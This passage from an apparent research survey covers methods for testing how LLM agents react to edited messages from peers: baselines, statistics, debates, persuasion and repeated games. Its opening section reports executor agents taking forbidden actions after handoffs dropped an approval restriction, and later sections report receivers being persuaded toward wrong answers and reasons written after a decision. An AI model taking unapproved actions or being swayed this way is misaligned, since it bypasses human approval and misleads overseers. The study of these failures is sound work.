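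Sun and colleagues scored separately whether the handoff still made the action conditional on approval and whether the executor avoided the forbidden action. These are the main results over six model configurations:

| Handoff | Restriction weakened or lost | Executor avoided the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct restatement (control) | 0% | 100% |
| Compression with fixed fields | 27.8% | 100% |
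| Precedent | 38.3% | 75.8% |
| Existing plan | 65.3% | 70.8% |
| Compression over several steps | 97.2% | 68.1% |
| Repeated low-risk notes | 76.4% | 66.7% |
| Deferral | 76.7% | 39.2% |

Handoffs often mentioned the topic but dropped the obligation. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing security approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document.

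The executor's instructions told it to treat the handoff as authoritative, stop for an explicit restriction and continue if there was only a caveat. An executor that went ahead after reading "formality" was following the message, so it would pass an edit test, and the fault lay with the handoff. Yet when Sun and colleagues replayed 64 weakened handoffs through two executors with an added prompt to check for visible authorisation, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the handoffs had not changed.

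They also ran the edit in the opposite direction, restoring to those 64 handoffs the label marking the restriction as a stop, the missing condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative. The executors then recognised the restriction in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and never took the forbidden action. This repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action, which could by itself have changed the choice. But there were still no forbidden actions when the experimenters left out the safe alternative and so kept the old recommendation. Leaving out the stop label had more effect, with recognition at only 40.6% and forbidden actions at 7.0%.

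In a related comparison with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the fact that approval was missing left them at 73.4%. The executors usually did not infer from the missing approval that they should stop, so they needed to be told.

The differences between models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning never took a forbidden action in the main runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning did so in 58.3%. But the restriction had weakened in 22.7% of the GPT-5.4-mini runs and 64.8% of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs, so the gap reflects how the handoffs were written as well as how the executors read them.

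### Messages written for another case

Replacing the whole message with one from another case is the easiest edit to automate, since the logs contain many candidates, but the resulting action is also the hardest to predict. If the inserted message names the new logo while the executor is handling an update, a careful executor should notice the mismatch and either ignore the message or ask about it. If the inserted message says only "Use the live server", the executor has no sign that it is misplaced and should follow it. An experimenter who wants a directional test should choose replacements like this second one, from cases where the planner wanted a different server.

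The diffusion agents could not tell when a message came from another question or case. On QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, each of two agents held one of the two facts needed. The receiver scored 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with one from another question. On the Dream-7B code task, accuracy was 9.8% with no message, about chance for ten codes, and zero with a message from another case. The zero suggests that the receiver was consistently following the wrong message, because a confused receiver should still have guessed right sometimes.

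The expected effect of a replacement also depends on what the original message said. Zhu replaced recommendations to an executor with neutral text of the same length, in tasks where acting before completing a required check broke a rule. When the original advised acting at once, the replacement reduced violations from 218 of 219 cases to 21. When the original advised checking first, the replacement increased violations from 0 of 713 cases to 39. An average over all the messages would have hidden this smaller, opposite effect. Zhu sorted the messages by their advice only afterwards, and the models had written that advice themselves, so the two groups may differ in other ways. In a further check on 192 cases, Zhu inserted recommendations known to be safe or risky. The safe ones lowered the violation rate and the risky ones raised it.

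## Baselines and statistics: how large a change counts

Suppose an experimenter swaps the servers in the planner's messages, and the executor's choice changes 15% of the time. Some of these choices would have changed without any edit, because the executor chooses partly at random. Others might have changed after a harmless edit, because the executor may react to almost any change in its prompt. The 15% is evidence about the planner's instruction only to the extent that it exceeds the rate these two causes would produce.

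### Flips without an edit

If a receiver takes action *a* with probability *p<sub>a</sub>*, two independent draws from the same prompt differ with probability

1 − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p<sub>a</sub>*².

An executor that picks the test server with probability 0.97 and the live server otherwise will flip between two runs about 6% of the time, even when the message is the same. If the probability of picking the test server is 0.6, the rate is 48%.

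In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) reject the common practice of comparing one output from before an edit with one from after it. They draw several outputs from each version of the prompt and measure the distance between the two sets. Then they pool the outputs, split them at random into two new sets, and measure again. If *c* of *B* such shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the *p*-value is (1 + *c*)/(1 + *B*). This permutation test needs only samples, so it works on any model. Their version compares the meanings of whole responses, which suits receivers that answer in free text.

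Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this randomness, as the repeated attempts by Luan and colleagues showed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks by three open-weight models. Success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs of the benchmark, and temperature zero did not reduce the spread. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies, so a rerun needs more repetitions than a replay.

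Temperature zero can also change what an experiment measures. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero in the same software. In the server example, temperature zero would hide a fall in the test server's probability from 0.97 to 0.60, because the test server remains the more likely choice, but it would turn a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 into a complete reversal. Near-ties are a problem at other temperatures too. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), hardware variation hardly affects token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8.

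Experimenters cannot choose the temperature for some current models. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers should leave the temperature out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and AWS's model card *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only allowed value. With these models, experimenters have to sample repeatedly and measure the noise.

### Every edit is several changes at once

Repeated sampling can show that an edit had an effect, but not which part of the edit caused it. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes every edit as a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that makes several changes at once. Changing a patient's gender in a text also changes the words, and a model may react to the new words rather than the new gender. Similarly, swapping "test" and "live" changes which server the message names first.

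Yang and colleagues made two edited versions of 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference. In one version, they swapped every gendered term. In the other, they had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence of each question, changing about the same share of its tokens. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and to 14.1% after the rewording, a difference well within chance. Without the rewording for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like gender bias.

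On a 70-billion-parameter version, the flip rate was 7.4% and the baseline was 6.0%, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.038). So the larger model does seem to react to gender, but only 1.4 percentage points of its flip rate are above the baseline.

The baseline paraphrase has to change as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. An edit's effect would therefore look too small beside a heavier paraphrase and too large beside a lighter one. To match the two, they count the tokens that the edit changes, prompt a model for a paraphrase that changes the same share, and measure the result, trying up to 50 times. One gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". Swapping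 the servers in the planner's message replaces two words, so a suitable match would be "Install the update on the test server, not the live one."

### Divergence, margin and the paired test

Flip rate can miss a shift in probability that leaves the most likely action unchanged, such as the fall from 0.97 to 0.60. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) registers it. For action distributions *P* before the edit and *Q* after it, with *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*),

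JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*Q* ‖ *M*).

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no action. The fall in probability from 0.97 to 0.60 gives a divergence of about 0.17. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the divergence reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed.

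Unlike flip rate and divergence, the log-odds margin, here log *p*(live) − log *p*(test), shows the direction of a change. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing the gender produced only 0.7 percentage points more flips than paraphrasing did. But making a biography female lowered the margin for "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. The model was usually so certain of its answer that a shift of this size rarely changed it.

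Whatever the measure, the comparison with the baseline should be paired. Some messages leave the executor close to a tie, where any edit is likely to change its choice, and others leave it nearly certain. Comparing two edits of the same message removes this variation. For message *i*, let

*d<sub>i</sub>* = JSD<sub>*i*</sub>(meaning-changing edit) − JSD<sub>*i*</sub>(baseline edit).

If *d̄* is the average difference between the edit's effect and the baseline's over *n* messages, and *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, the test statistic is *t* = *d̄*/(*s*/√*n*). A large positive value means that the edit had more effect than the baseline. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues resample the cases with replacement 1,000 times, keeping each case's two edits together, and check how often the difference disappears. Running many tests also requires a stricter significance threshold,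 so they use 0.05/12, or about 0.004, within each group of twelve tests.

Closed models restrict these options. Flip rates can be computed from the receiver's actions alone, but an exact divergence or margin requires its token probabilities. The OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that token probabilities are not returned for reasoning models. OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-6 Astra* states that reasoning cannot be switched off for that model. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that supply the beginning of its answer, which rules out the quick readout that Batra and colleagues used on open models.

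The experimenter can still estimate both measures by sampling each version of the prompt many times and counting actions. Two small samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly, so the estimated divergence will usually be above zero even if the edit did nothing. A permutation test accounts for this because the shuffled samples have the same bias. For the margin, adding half a count to each action avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The paired test works with any of these estimates.

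Closed models may also restrict which message can be edited. According to the AWS card, Claude Fable 5.1 ties its saved reasoning to the conversation that preceded it and rejects a request if those earlier turns have changed. An experimenter could edit the newest message, but not one that came before saved reasoning in the history.

### Five effects out of 120

The main experiment in *Compared to What?* revisits a study that found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It uses 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needs resources such as tests. The four edits are swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and adding expressive ones such as "really". The three questions, four edits, five measures and two models (Llama 3.1 8B and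 70B) make 120 tests.

The effect was larger than the matched paraphrase's in only five tests. All five concerned expressive language on the 8B model. Because their measures overlap, they come from only two of its three questions.

A method that rejects so much might be too strict, so Yang and colleagues ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B model in 96%, both far above the paraphrase baseline. For a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. Only one measure, on the 8B model, was significant, and only just (*p* = 0.046). An edit test on the executor could copy both controls. For the positive control, the experimenter would ask which server the message names after a swap. For the negative control, the experimenter would change an irrelevant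 detail, such as the minute the message was sent.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes a real effect harder to detect. The medical sets are small. The paraphrases also matched large edits poorly. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and the rest changed too little. Paraphrases that change too little make the negative results more convincing but the five positive ones less so. A negative result therefore means that the test did not detect a larger effect from the edit than from rewording.

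Another of their re-analyses shows why this wording matters. In 70 invented decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, changing the person from white to Black shifted the 70B model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Neither this change nor any of the other 13 demographic changes passed the test against paraphrase. But the tests compared only the sizes of the shifts, not their direction. Paraphrases can shift individual answers just as far while their effects cancel out on average, so a consistent shift in one direction could fail such a test. Negations and value swaps therefore need a test of direction as well as size.

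### Messages written for another question

The evidence so far concerns edited prompts. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for text messages between agents. A helper model writes background knowledge for a multiple-choice question without answering it, and a receiver reads this message and answers the question. The receiver was also given messages that the helper had written for a different question. Zhang and Emu used this kind of control to separate the effect of a message's presence from the effect of its content. Dummy messages serve a similar purpose in repeated games. The figures below give the share of answers that differ from those the receiver gave with no message.

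| Receiver | Questions | Changed by the real message | Changed by another question's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | OpenBookQA | 45.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | ARC-Challenge | 48.5% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | OpenBookQA | 23.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ARC-Challenge | 17.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | OpenBookQA | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 21.2% | 20.3% |

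Sampling noise cannot explain these changes, because rerunning the receiver with an unchanged prompt reproduced every answer. For the 8B model, a message about the wrong question changed almost as many answers as the real message. On OpenBookQA, however, the real messages improved accuracy more. They corrected 46 wrong answers and made 18 right answers wrong, a net gain of 28. Messages about the wrong question corrected 31 and made 24 wrong, a net gain of 7.

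Li and colleagues then examined a common argument for adding messages, which relies on an oracle that sees the receiver's answers with and without help and picks a correct one whenever there is one. A much higher score for the oracle than for the receiver alone is taken as a sign that the messages add knowledge. However, the oracle can benefit from any kind of change, because it keeps the lucky changes and discards the harmful ones. Li and colleagues replaced the real help, which came as text or as the helper's internal vectors, with two inputs that had no answer-specific content: a message from another question, and the same question with its options reordered. After they matched the number of changed answers, these inputs reproduced a median 76% of the oracle's gain across the seven rows of the table (95% interval 68% to 89%).

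The result shows that an oracle's gain is weak evidence that receivers used the messages' content. It does not mean that 76% of a message's value is unrelated to its content. Li and colleagues rule out that reading, because the real and the content-free inputs changed answers to different questions.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. If the executor's choice stays the same in all ten cases, the true flip rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. To call an effect negligible, an experimenter has to set a tolerance in advance and show that the upper end of the confidence interval lies below it.

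Li and colleagues test whether a receiver can skip messages without changing more than 5% of the affected answers. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no changes in *n* cases would be 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. They require this chance to be below 0.001, which takes at least 135 cases even if no answers change. The more common threshold of 0.05 would take at least 59.

Their tolerance applies to the raw rate of changed answers, which works because their receivers do not sample at random. An executor that changes its answer 6% of the time by chance would exceed that tolerance even without an edit, so its tolerance should apply to the excess over a baseline. How much excess to tolerate depends on the stakes. Five percentage points might be acceptable for choosing a server but not for deleting customer records.

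A small average can also hide a large effect on some cases. In one of Li and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro, where the helper sent internal vectors instead of text, skipping the message changed 37 of 1,069 answers, or 3.5%. It changed 12 of the 72 engineering answers, or 17%.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter takes 200 of the planner's messages, each of which names one server to use, and records the executor's action after each. In separate replays, the executor then reads the same message, a matched paraphrase, a negation and a value swap, and acts again after each. The experimenter decided beforehand to treat an excess under 10 percentage points as negligible. Here are two possible outcomes.

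| What the executor reads the second time | Actions changed, clear result | Actions changed, inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|
| The same message | 12 (6%) | 40 (20%) |
| Matched paraphrase | 16 (8%) | 56 (28%) |
| Negation | 150 (75%) | 60 (30%) |
| Value swap | 176 (88%) | 66 (33%) |

To compare the value swap with the paraphrase, let *b* be the number of messages for which only the swap changed the action, and *c* the number for which only the paraphrase did. The difference in flip rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

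√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

In the clear result, *b* is 166 and *c* is 6. The difference is 80 points, with a 95% interval of 73.5 to 86.5. Of the 176 changed actions, 174 went to the server named in the swapped message, and in the other two the executor stopped to ask. The changes after the negation are evidence against the explanation that the executor simply uses the first server named.

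The rate of changed actions was 2 points higher with the paraphrase than with the repeated message. Ten actions changed only with the paraphrase and 6 only with the repeat, which gives an interval of −1.9 to 5.9 points for the difference. The upper end is below 10 points, so the experimenter can call the effect of these paraphrases negligible.

In the inconclusive result, *b* is 34 and *c* is 24. The swap changed more actions than the paraphrase did, by 5 percentage points, with an interval of −2.4 to 12.4. The interval includes zero and extends past 10, so the result shows neither that the content mattered nor that its effect was negligible. Reporting only that the swap changed a third of the actions would omit this uncertainty.

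More data could narrow the interval enough to support a conclusion. With 800 messages and the same proportions, it would run from 1.3 to 8.7 points. The effect of the content would then be real but negligible by the experimenter's own standard. Sampling several actions for each version of a message would also narrow the interval, because much of the noise comes from sampling only one.

### Paraphrase as both test and baseline

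In this design, paraphrases both test whether the receiver follows the wording and serve as the baseline for edits to the meaning. These uses conflict because paraphrasing changes the actions of a receiver that follows wording, which raises the baseline. For the executor that uses the first server named, if the paraphrases reverse the order of the servers, both the paraphrase and the value swap will change nearly every action. The difference between the two rates of change is then close to zero, as it would be for an executor that ignores messages.

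Repeat sampling separates these two executors. One that ignores messages will have about the same flip rate after a paraphrase as after rereading the original message, while one that follows word order will have a far higher flip rate after the paraphrase. In the inconclusive result above, the flip rate was 8 points higher after the paraphrase than after the repeat, with an interval of about 1 to 15, so wording seems to have had some effect.

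Repeat sampling alone would be too weak a baseline for the meaning-changing edits. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and compared the effect of each edit with the variation among repeated answers. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a change larger than this variation, but only 2 of those also exceeded the change produced by a matched paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the stricter baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

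Adding an irrelevant sentence elsewhere in the prompt measures how often actions change when the text changes but the planner's message does not. Repeat sampling cannot measure this because it leaves the whole prompt unchanged. Suppose the experimenter in the invented example adds "The office closes at six" to the executor's notes. If this changes 21% of the actions, close to the 20% from repeating the message, the 28% after a paraphrase probably reflects the planner's wording. If it also changes 28%, the executor is sensitive to new text in general, and the paraphrase result shows nothing specific to how it processes messages.

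The added sentence should be about as long as the edit. In the medical experiment, Yang and colleagues also used the fixed sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Uncertain and expressive language had significantly larger effects than this sentence on several questions, but those edits also changed far more text. Such a sentence can also affect the output. When Yang and colleagues put "This patient record has been reviewed" in front of descriptions of patients in pain, the probability that GPT-2 Large, an old model, would refuse treatment changed significantly for all eight demographic groups.

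## What edited debates and games show about reasons, sources and style

When a receiver changes its answer after reading a peer's message, the cause could be the peer's conclusion, the argument for it, the receiver's view of the peer, or the amount of text. Several recent experiments edited messages to separate these causes. Most used debates or exam questions, where a changed answer shows whether the receiver moved towards the peer. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* used repeated games and measured how steadily an agent sticks to one action, so its results don't measure movement towards a peer.

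### The conclusion and the argument

Batra and colleagues staged debates between three copies of the same model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Gemma-4-E4B-it. Each copy answered a question alone, then read what the other two wrote and answered again. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral and political choices, and requests that a model might have to refuse.

They took first-round cases in which at least one peer disagreed with the receiver and prepared four versions of the peers' messages: the full text, the final-answer line alone, everything except that line, and no peer text. For each version they measured the receiver's margin (the log-odds of the peer's answer against the receiver's own earlier one) before the receiver wrote anything. The table shows how many logits each version moved the margin on Qwen, compared with no peer text. A shift of *x* logits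 multiplies the odds by e<sup>*x*</sup>.

| Questions | Full message | Answer only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.95 | 0.59 | 1.31 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 2.86 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| Values and moral judgement | 1.97 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| Safety and refusal | 1.23 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

Over all questions, the bare answer multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by about 1.8, and the reasons alone multiplied them by about 3.7. As a share of the two separate effects, the reasons account for

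1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31) ≈ 69%.

The share was 60% on Gemma, and between 65% and 70% for all three models on questions about values. On Qwen, the separate effects of the answer and the reasons add up to 1.90, close to the full message's effect of 1.95. On Llama, their sum is 0.69 lower than the full message's effect, so the answer and the reasons had more effect together than separately. On Gemma, the sum is 0.43 higher, so the two effects partly overlapped.

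This edit tests content because it removes part of the message and keeps the source label, but it does not isolate the argument. Deleting the last line can leave earlier statements of the answer, such as "so it must be C", and the reasons are longer than a single line, so some of the 1.31 logits may come from a restated conclusion or from length. A closer comparison would cut every mention of the answer from the reasons and pad the bare answer to the same length.

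### Answers that changed before the reasoning began

The early readout of the margin matched between about half and two thirds of the answers that changed during debate, depending on the model. To check whether models also settle on new answers early without peer influence, Batra and colleagues ran the same copies for the same number of rounds without showing them each other's answers. Among the answers that changed in this condition, the readout matched only 22.3% on Qwen, 35.4% on Llama and 12.6% on Gemma. Reading peers' answers therefore seems to determine many new answers before the receiver writes any reasoning.

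Two further checks on Qwen replaced the receiver's reasoning with other text before forcing an answer. Neutral filler of the same length left the gap between debate and solitary thinking intact (62.9% against 15.6%), so the extra tokens did not matter. Reasoning about a different question nearly closed the gap (52.6% against 48.0%), mainly because the figure for solitary thinking more than doubled. This second check is hard to interpret because many of the questions have only two options. If the irrelevant reasoning weakened the old answer's influence on the receiver, the forced answer would match the new one about half the time by chance.

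The comparison separates the effect of seeing peers' messages from the effect of extra thinking time. It cannot show whether the messages' content, wording or source determined the answer. It still affects how much a supervisor should trust a receiver's explanation, because reasons written after a decision may justify it rather than explain how it was made.

### Length without argument

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how a persuader's success changes when it sends its chain of thought along with its argument. They used seven models, ranging from 7-billion-parameter open models to DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and tested some both with and without reasoning. The persuader argued for an assigned wrong option on an MMLU exam question to a receiver that had answered correctly alone. Including the chain of thought raised the persuasion rate, the share of cases in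 which the receiver then chose that exact option, by 21 percentage points on average.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the chain of thought with other text and left the argument unchanged. Hunyuan-7B was the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B was the receiver.

| Text sent with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's chain of thought | 65.8% |
| Blank padding of the same length | 62.3% |
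| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4% |

Blank padding produced most of the gain that the real chain of thought did, and longer padding worked better. The rate rose from 47.0% with 20 padding tokens to 67.8% with 1,000. Over the same range, it rose from 54.7% to 66.2% with random tokens and from 62.3% to 77.1% with the repeated conclusion.

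Repetition itself seems to matter less than these figures suggest. Zhao and colleagues also fixed the total length at 362 tokens, the average length of the real chain of thought, and filled it with padding and one to ten extra copies of the conclusion. The persuasion rate stayed between 72.4% and 74.9% regardless of how many copies there were or where they appeared.

These edits isolate length, a surface feature of the wording. Content matters too, since the argument was less persuasive with Gemini's chain of thought than with none, probably because the chain of thought conflicted with the argument.

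The size of the length effect is less certain. The substitution tests used only one pair of models, and long runs of padding or random tokens are unlike anything a receiver normally reads. The correct answer was also always option A and the assigned wrong answer always option D, so filler that only pushed the receiver towards later options would look like persuasion. Swapping the two positions in the main comparison changed the rates but not the pattern across models. Sending the filler without any argument would show how often receivers move to D without being persuaded.

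### Longer arguments in company

Length had a much smaller effect in most of the tests in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026). A receiver model read the opinions of five peers and made the final decision. In the length test, four peers answered honestly and one argued for a wrong answer, using between one sentence and three paragraphs. The peers and the receiver were all copies of the same model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the receiver's accuracy for some of the question sets.

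| Questions | 7B, one sentence | 7B, three paragraphs | 14B, one sentence | 14B, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes, evidence missing | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Gender stereotypes, evidence given | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 35.5% | 33.5% | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| Choosing a software tool | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The questions about stereotypes come from a benchmark called BBQ. In half of them, the passage identifies the right person. In the other half, the evidence is missing and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The larger model lost about ten points, but only on questions where the passage contained the answer. It may have been too ready to accept that the evidence was insufficient, which helps on the other questions. In one example, the passage described an experienced therapist helping a nervous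 man at a crisis centre, and the receiver agreed with a long argument that this did not establish who provided the counselling.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no subject group lost more than three points with either model. Yet Zhao and colleagues found large effects of length on similar questions with Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver, so a difference between receivers cannot explain why the results differ. The honest peers in Ko and colleagues' experiment are a more likely reason. When all five peers argued for the wrong answer in a single sentence, the 7B receiver's accuracy in science and engineering fell from 36.5% to 17.5%. Accuracy also has less room to fall when the receiver gets only about a third of the questions right, whereas Zhao and colleagues kept only questions that the receiver had answered correctly.

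The two edits also differ. In the 14B tests on gender stereotypes with evidence given, the adversary's argument grew from about 53 words to 254 and the extra words added claims, so content and length changed together. Padding changes only length, which makes it better evidence that length can persuade by itself, but the tests with five peers are closer to the conditions in which many receivers work.

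### Whose argument the receiver thinks it is reading

In the debates, each prompt has a slot for the receiver's own last answer and others for the peers' answers. Batra and colleagues swapped the text in the receiver's slot with the text of a peer that disagreed, so the peer's argument was labelled as the receiver's own and vice versa. They also varied whether the receiver's slot came before or after the others. Labelling a text as the receiver's own moved the margin towards that text by 0.749 logits on Qwen, 1.086 on Llama and 1.302 on Gemma. Changing the slot's position moved the margin by at most 0.032 logits.

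Swapping the labels on the two texts isolates the effect of the source label about as well as an edit can, because every word of both texts stays the same. On Gemma, changing the label multiplied the odds by 3.7. But because the swap changes both labels at once, it cannot show whether the receiver gave more weight to the text labeled as its own or less weight to the text labeled as a peer's.

In a related experiment, the receiver saw a short parenthetical description of the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. All six descriptions had the same number of tokens. The figures are shifts in the margin towards the peer's answer, in logits.

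| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of member of the public | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.793 |
| Strong record instead of poor record | 0.560 | 0.876 | 1.905 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.203 | −0.985 | −0.966 |

Track record had more effect than status on every model. When the peer had a poor record, describing it as a professor instead of a member of the public moved the margin by only 0.010 on Qwen, and moved it away from the peer on the other two models. Qwen had encoded the status, since a simple classifier could usually identify it from the model's internal state, but this information had little effect on the answer Qwen chose.

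This experiment also isolates source, but its comparison between status and record is uneven. "Poor record" gives a reason to distrust the peer, whereas "ordinary member of the public" is merely unimpressive. Comparing a strong record with an unknown one would be a fairer match for comparing a professor with an ordinary person. Status still affected Gemma's answers, as the professor title more than doubled the odds that it gave the peer's answer.

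### Steadiness in repeated games

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and not binding. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, pairs of agents play ten rounds of one of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each game has two actions, A and B, and both players do better if both choose A than if both choose B. In half the runs, each agent sends the other one short sentence before every round. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Granite 3.3 8B.

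Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Most of the drop came from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents alternated between A and B in every round.

To find out which property of a message had this effect, the experimenters replayed recorded decisions with only the latest message changed. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of action A in round *t*, the chance that independent choices in two successive rounds differ is

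*E* = *p<sub>t</sub>*(1 − *p*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) + (1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*)*p*<sub>*t*+1</sub>.

This expected switching measures only how steady an agent's choices are. An agent that plays A with probability 0.9 in both rounds has *E* = 0.18, and so does one that plays A with probability 0.1 in both, so a message that moved an agent from the first policy to the second would leave *E* unchanged. The measure therefore cannot test the directional condition, and a large effect in the following table does not mean that the receiver did what its partner asked.

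The figures show how many percentage points each version of the latest message reduced expected switching by, compared with no message. A negative figure means that expected switching increased.

| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's text, labelled as the partner's | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Receiver's text, labelled as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
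| Partner's text, labelled as the receiver's | 4.38 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −2.10 |
| Receiver's text, labelled as the receiver's | 4.73 | 1.59 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Irrelevant text, not labelled as a message | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows contain the same text under different labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of source. On Qwen, the label accounts for about two thirds of the effect. The first two rows show that the real author made almost no difference. Comparing irrelevant text without a partner's label to no message tests the effect of having any message present, which accounts for all of the effect on Falcon. Comparing the partner's real text with irrelevant text under the same label tests content and wording together. The real text was steadier by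 21.12 points on Qwen, 4.93 on Falcon, 5.95 on Gemma and 10.17 on Granite.

The near-zero results for Gemma and Granite in the first row conceal some activity. Expected switching splits exactly into two parts:

*E* = (*p*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *p<sub>t</sub>*)² + [*p<sub>t</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*) + *p*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)].

The squared term measures how far the policy moves between rounds, and the bracket measures how undecided the agent is within each round. On Gemma and Granite, the partner's message made the agent more decided but also moved its policy more between rounds, and the two effects cancelled out. The replays also kept all earlier messages in the history. This may be why deleting the latest message hardly affected Granite, even though communication throughout the game had cut its switching by 73.5 points.

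### Why a label reversed the effect of irrelevant text

The irrelevant text consisted of four statements such as "The sky is blue" and "Seven is odd". On Qwen, it made play 7.39 points steadier without a partner's label and 8.19 points less steady with one. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* shows that the label and the content interact but does not test why.

The wording of the prompts suggests one explanation. The version without a partner's label still had a heading that marked the text as extra and unrelated, so the receiver could disregard it. The other version introduced the same statements as a message from the counterpart, and the receiver was under instructions to expect strategic messages and evaluate them critically. A partner that answers with trivia gives no hint of its next move and might seem evasive or broken. A receiver that is less sure of its partner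 may well play less steadily.

The sign also reversed on Falcon and Granite, and on Gemma the partner's label turned a slight loss of steadiness into a large one, so an explanation specific to Qwen would not be enough. An experimenter could test the suggested explanation by adding a notice that a technical fault had garbled the partner's message. If the receiver had treated the trivia as evidence of its partner's intentions, the notice should restore most of its steadiness. Until someone runs such a test, the result is mainly a warning about baselines, because text that looks neutral to an experimenter may still affect a model when it is labelled as a partner's message.

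Labelling a text as the receiver's own gave it more influence in the debates, but in the games a partner's text lost most of its steadying effect on Qwen when it was labelled this way. Both results can be right despite the apparent conflict, partly because the two experiments measured different outcomes. The texts also differ in why they are useful. A debater's argument bears on the answer whoever wrote it, while a player's sentence is useful mostly as evidence of what that player will do, and relabelling it as the receiver's own removes that evidence.

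### The same words after a different move

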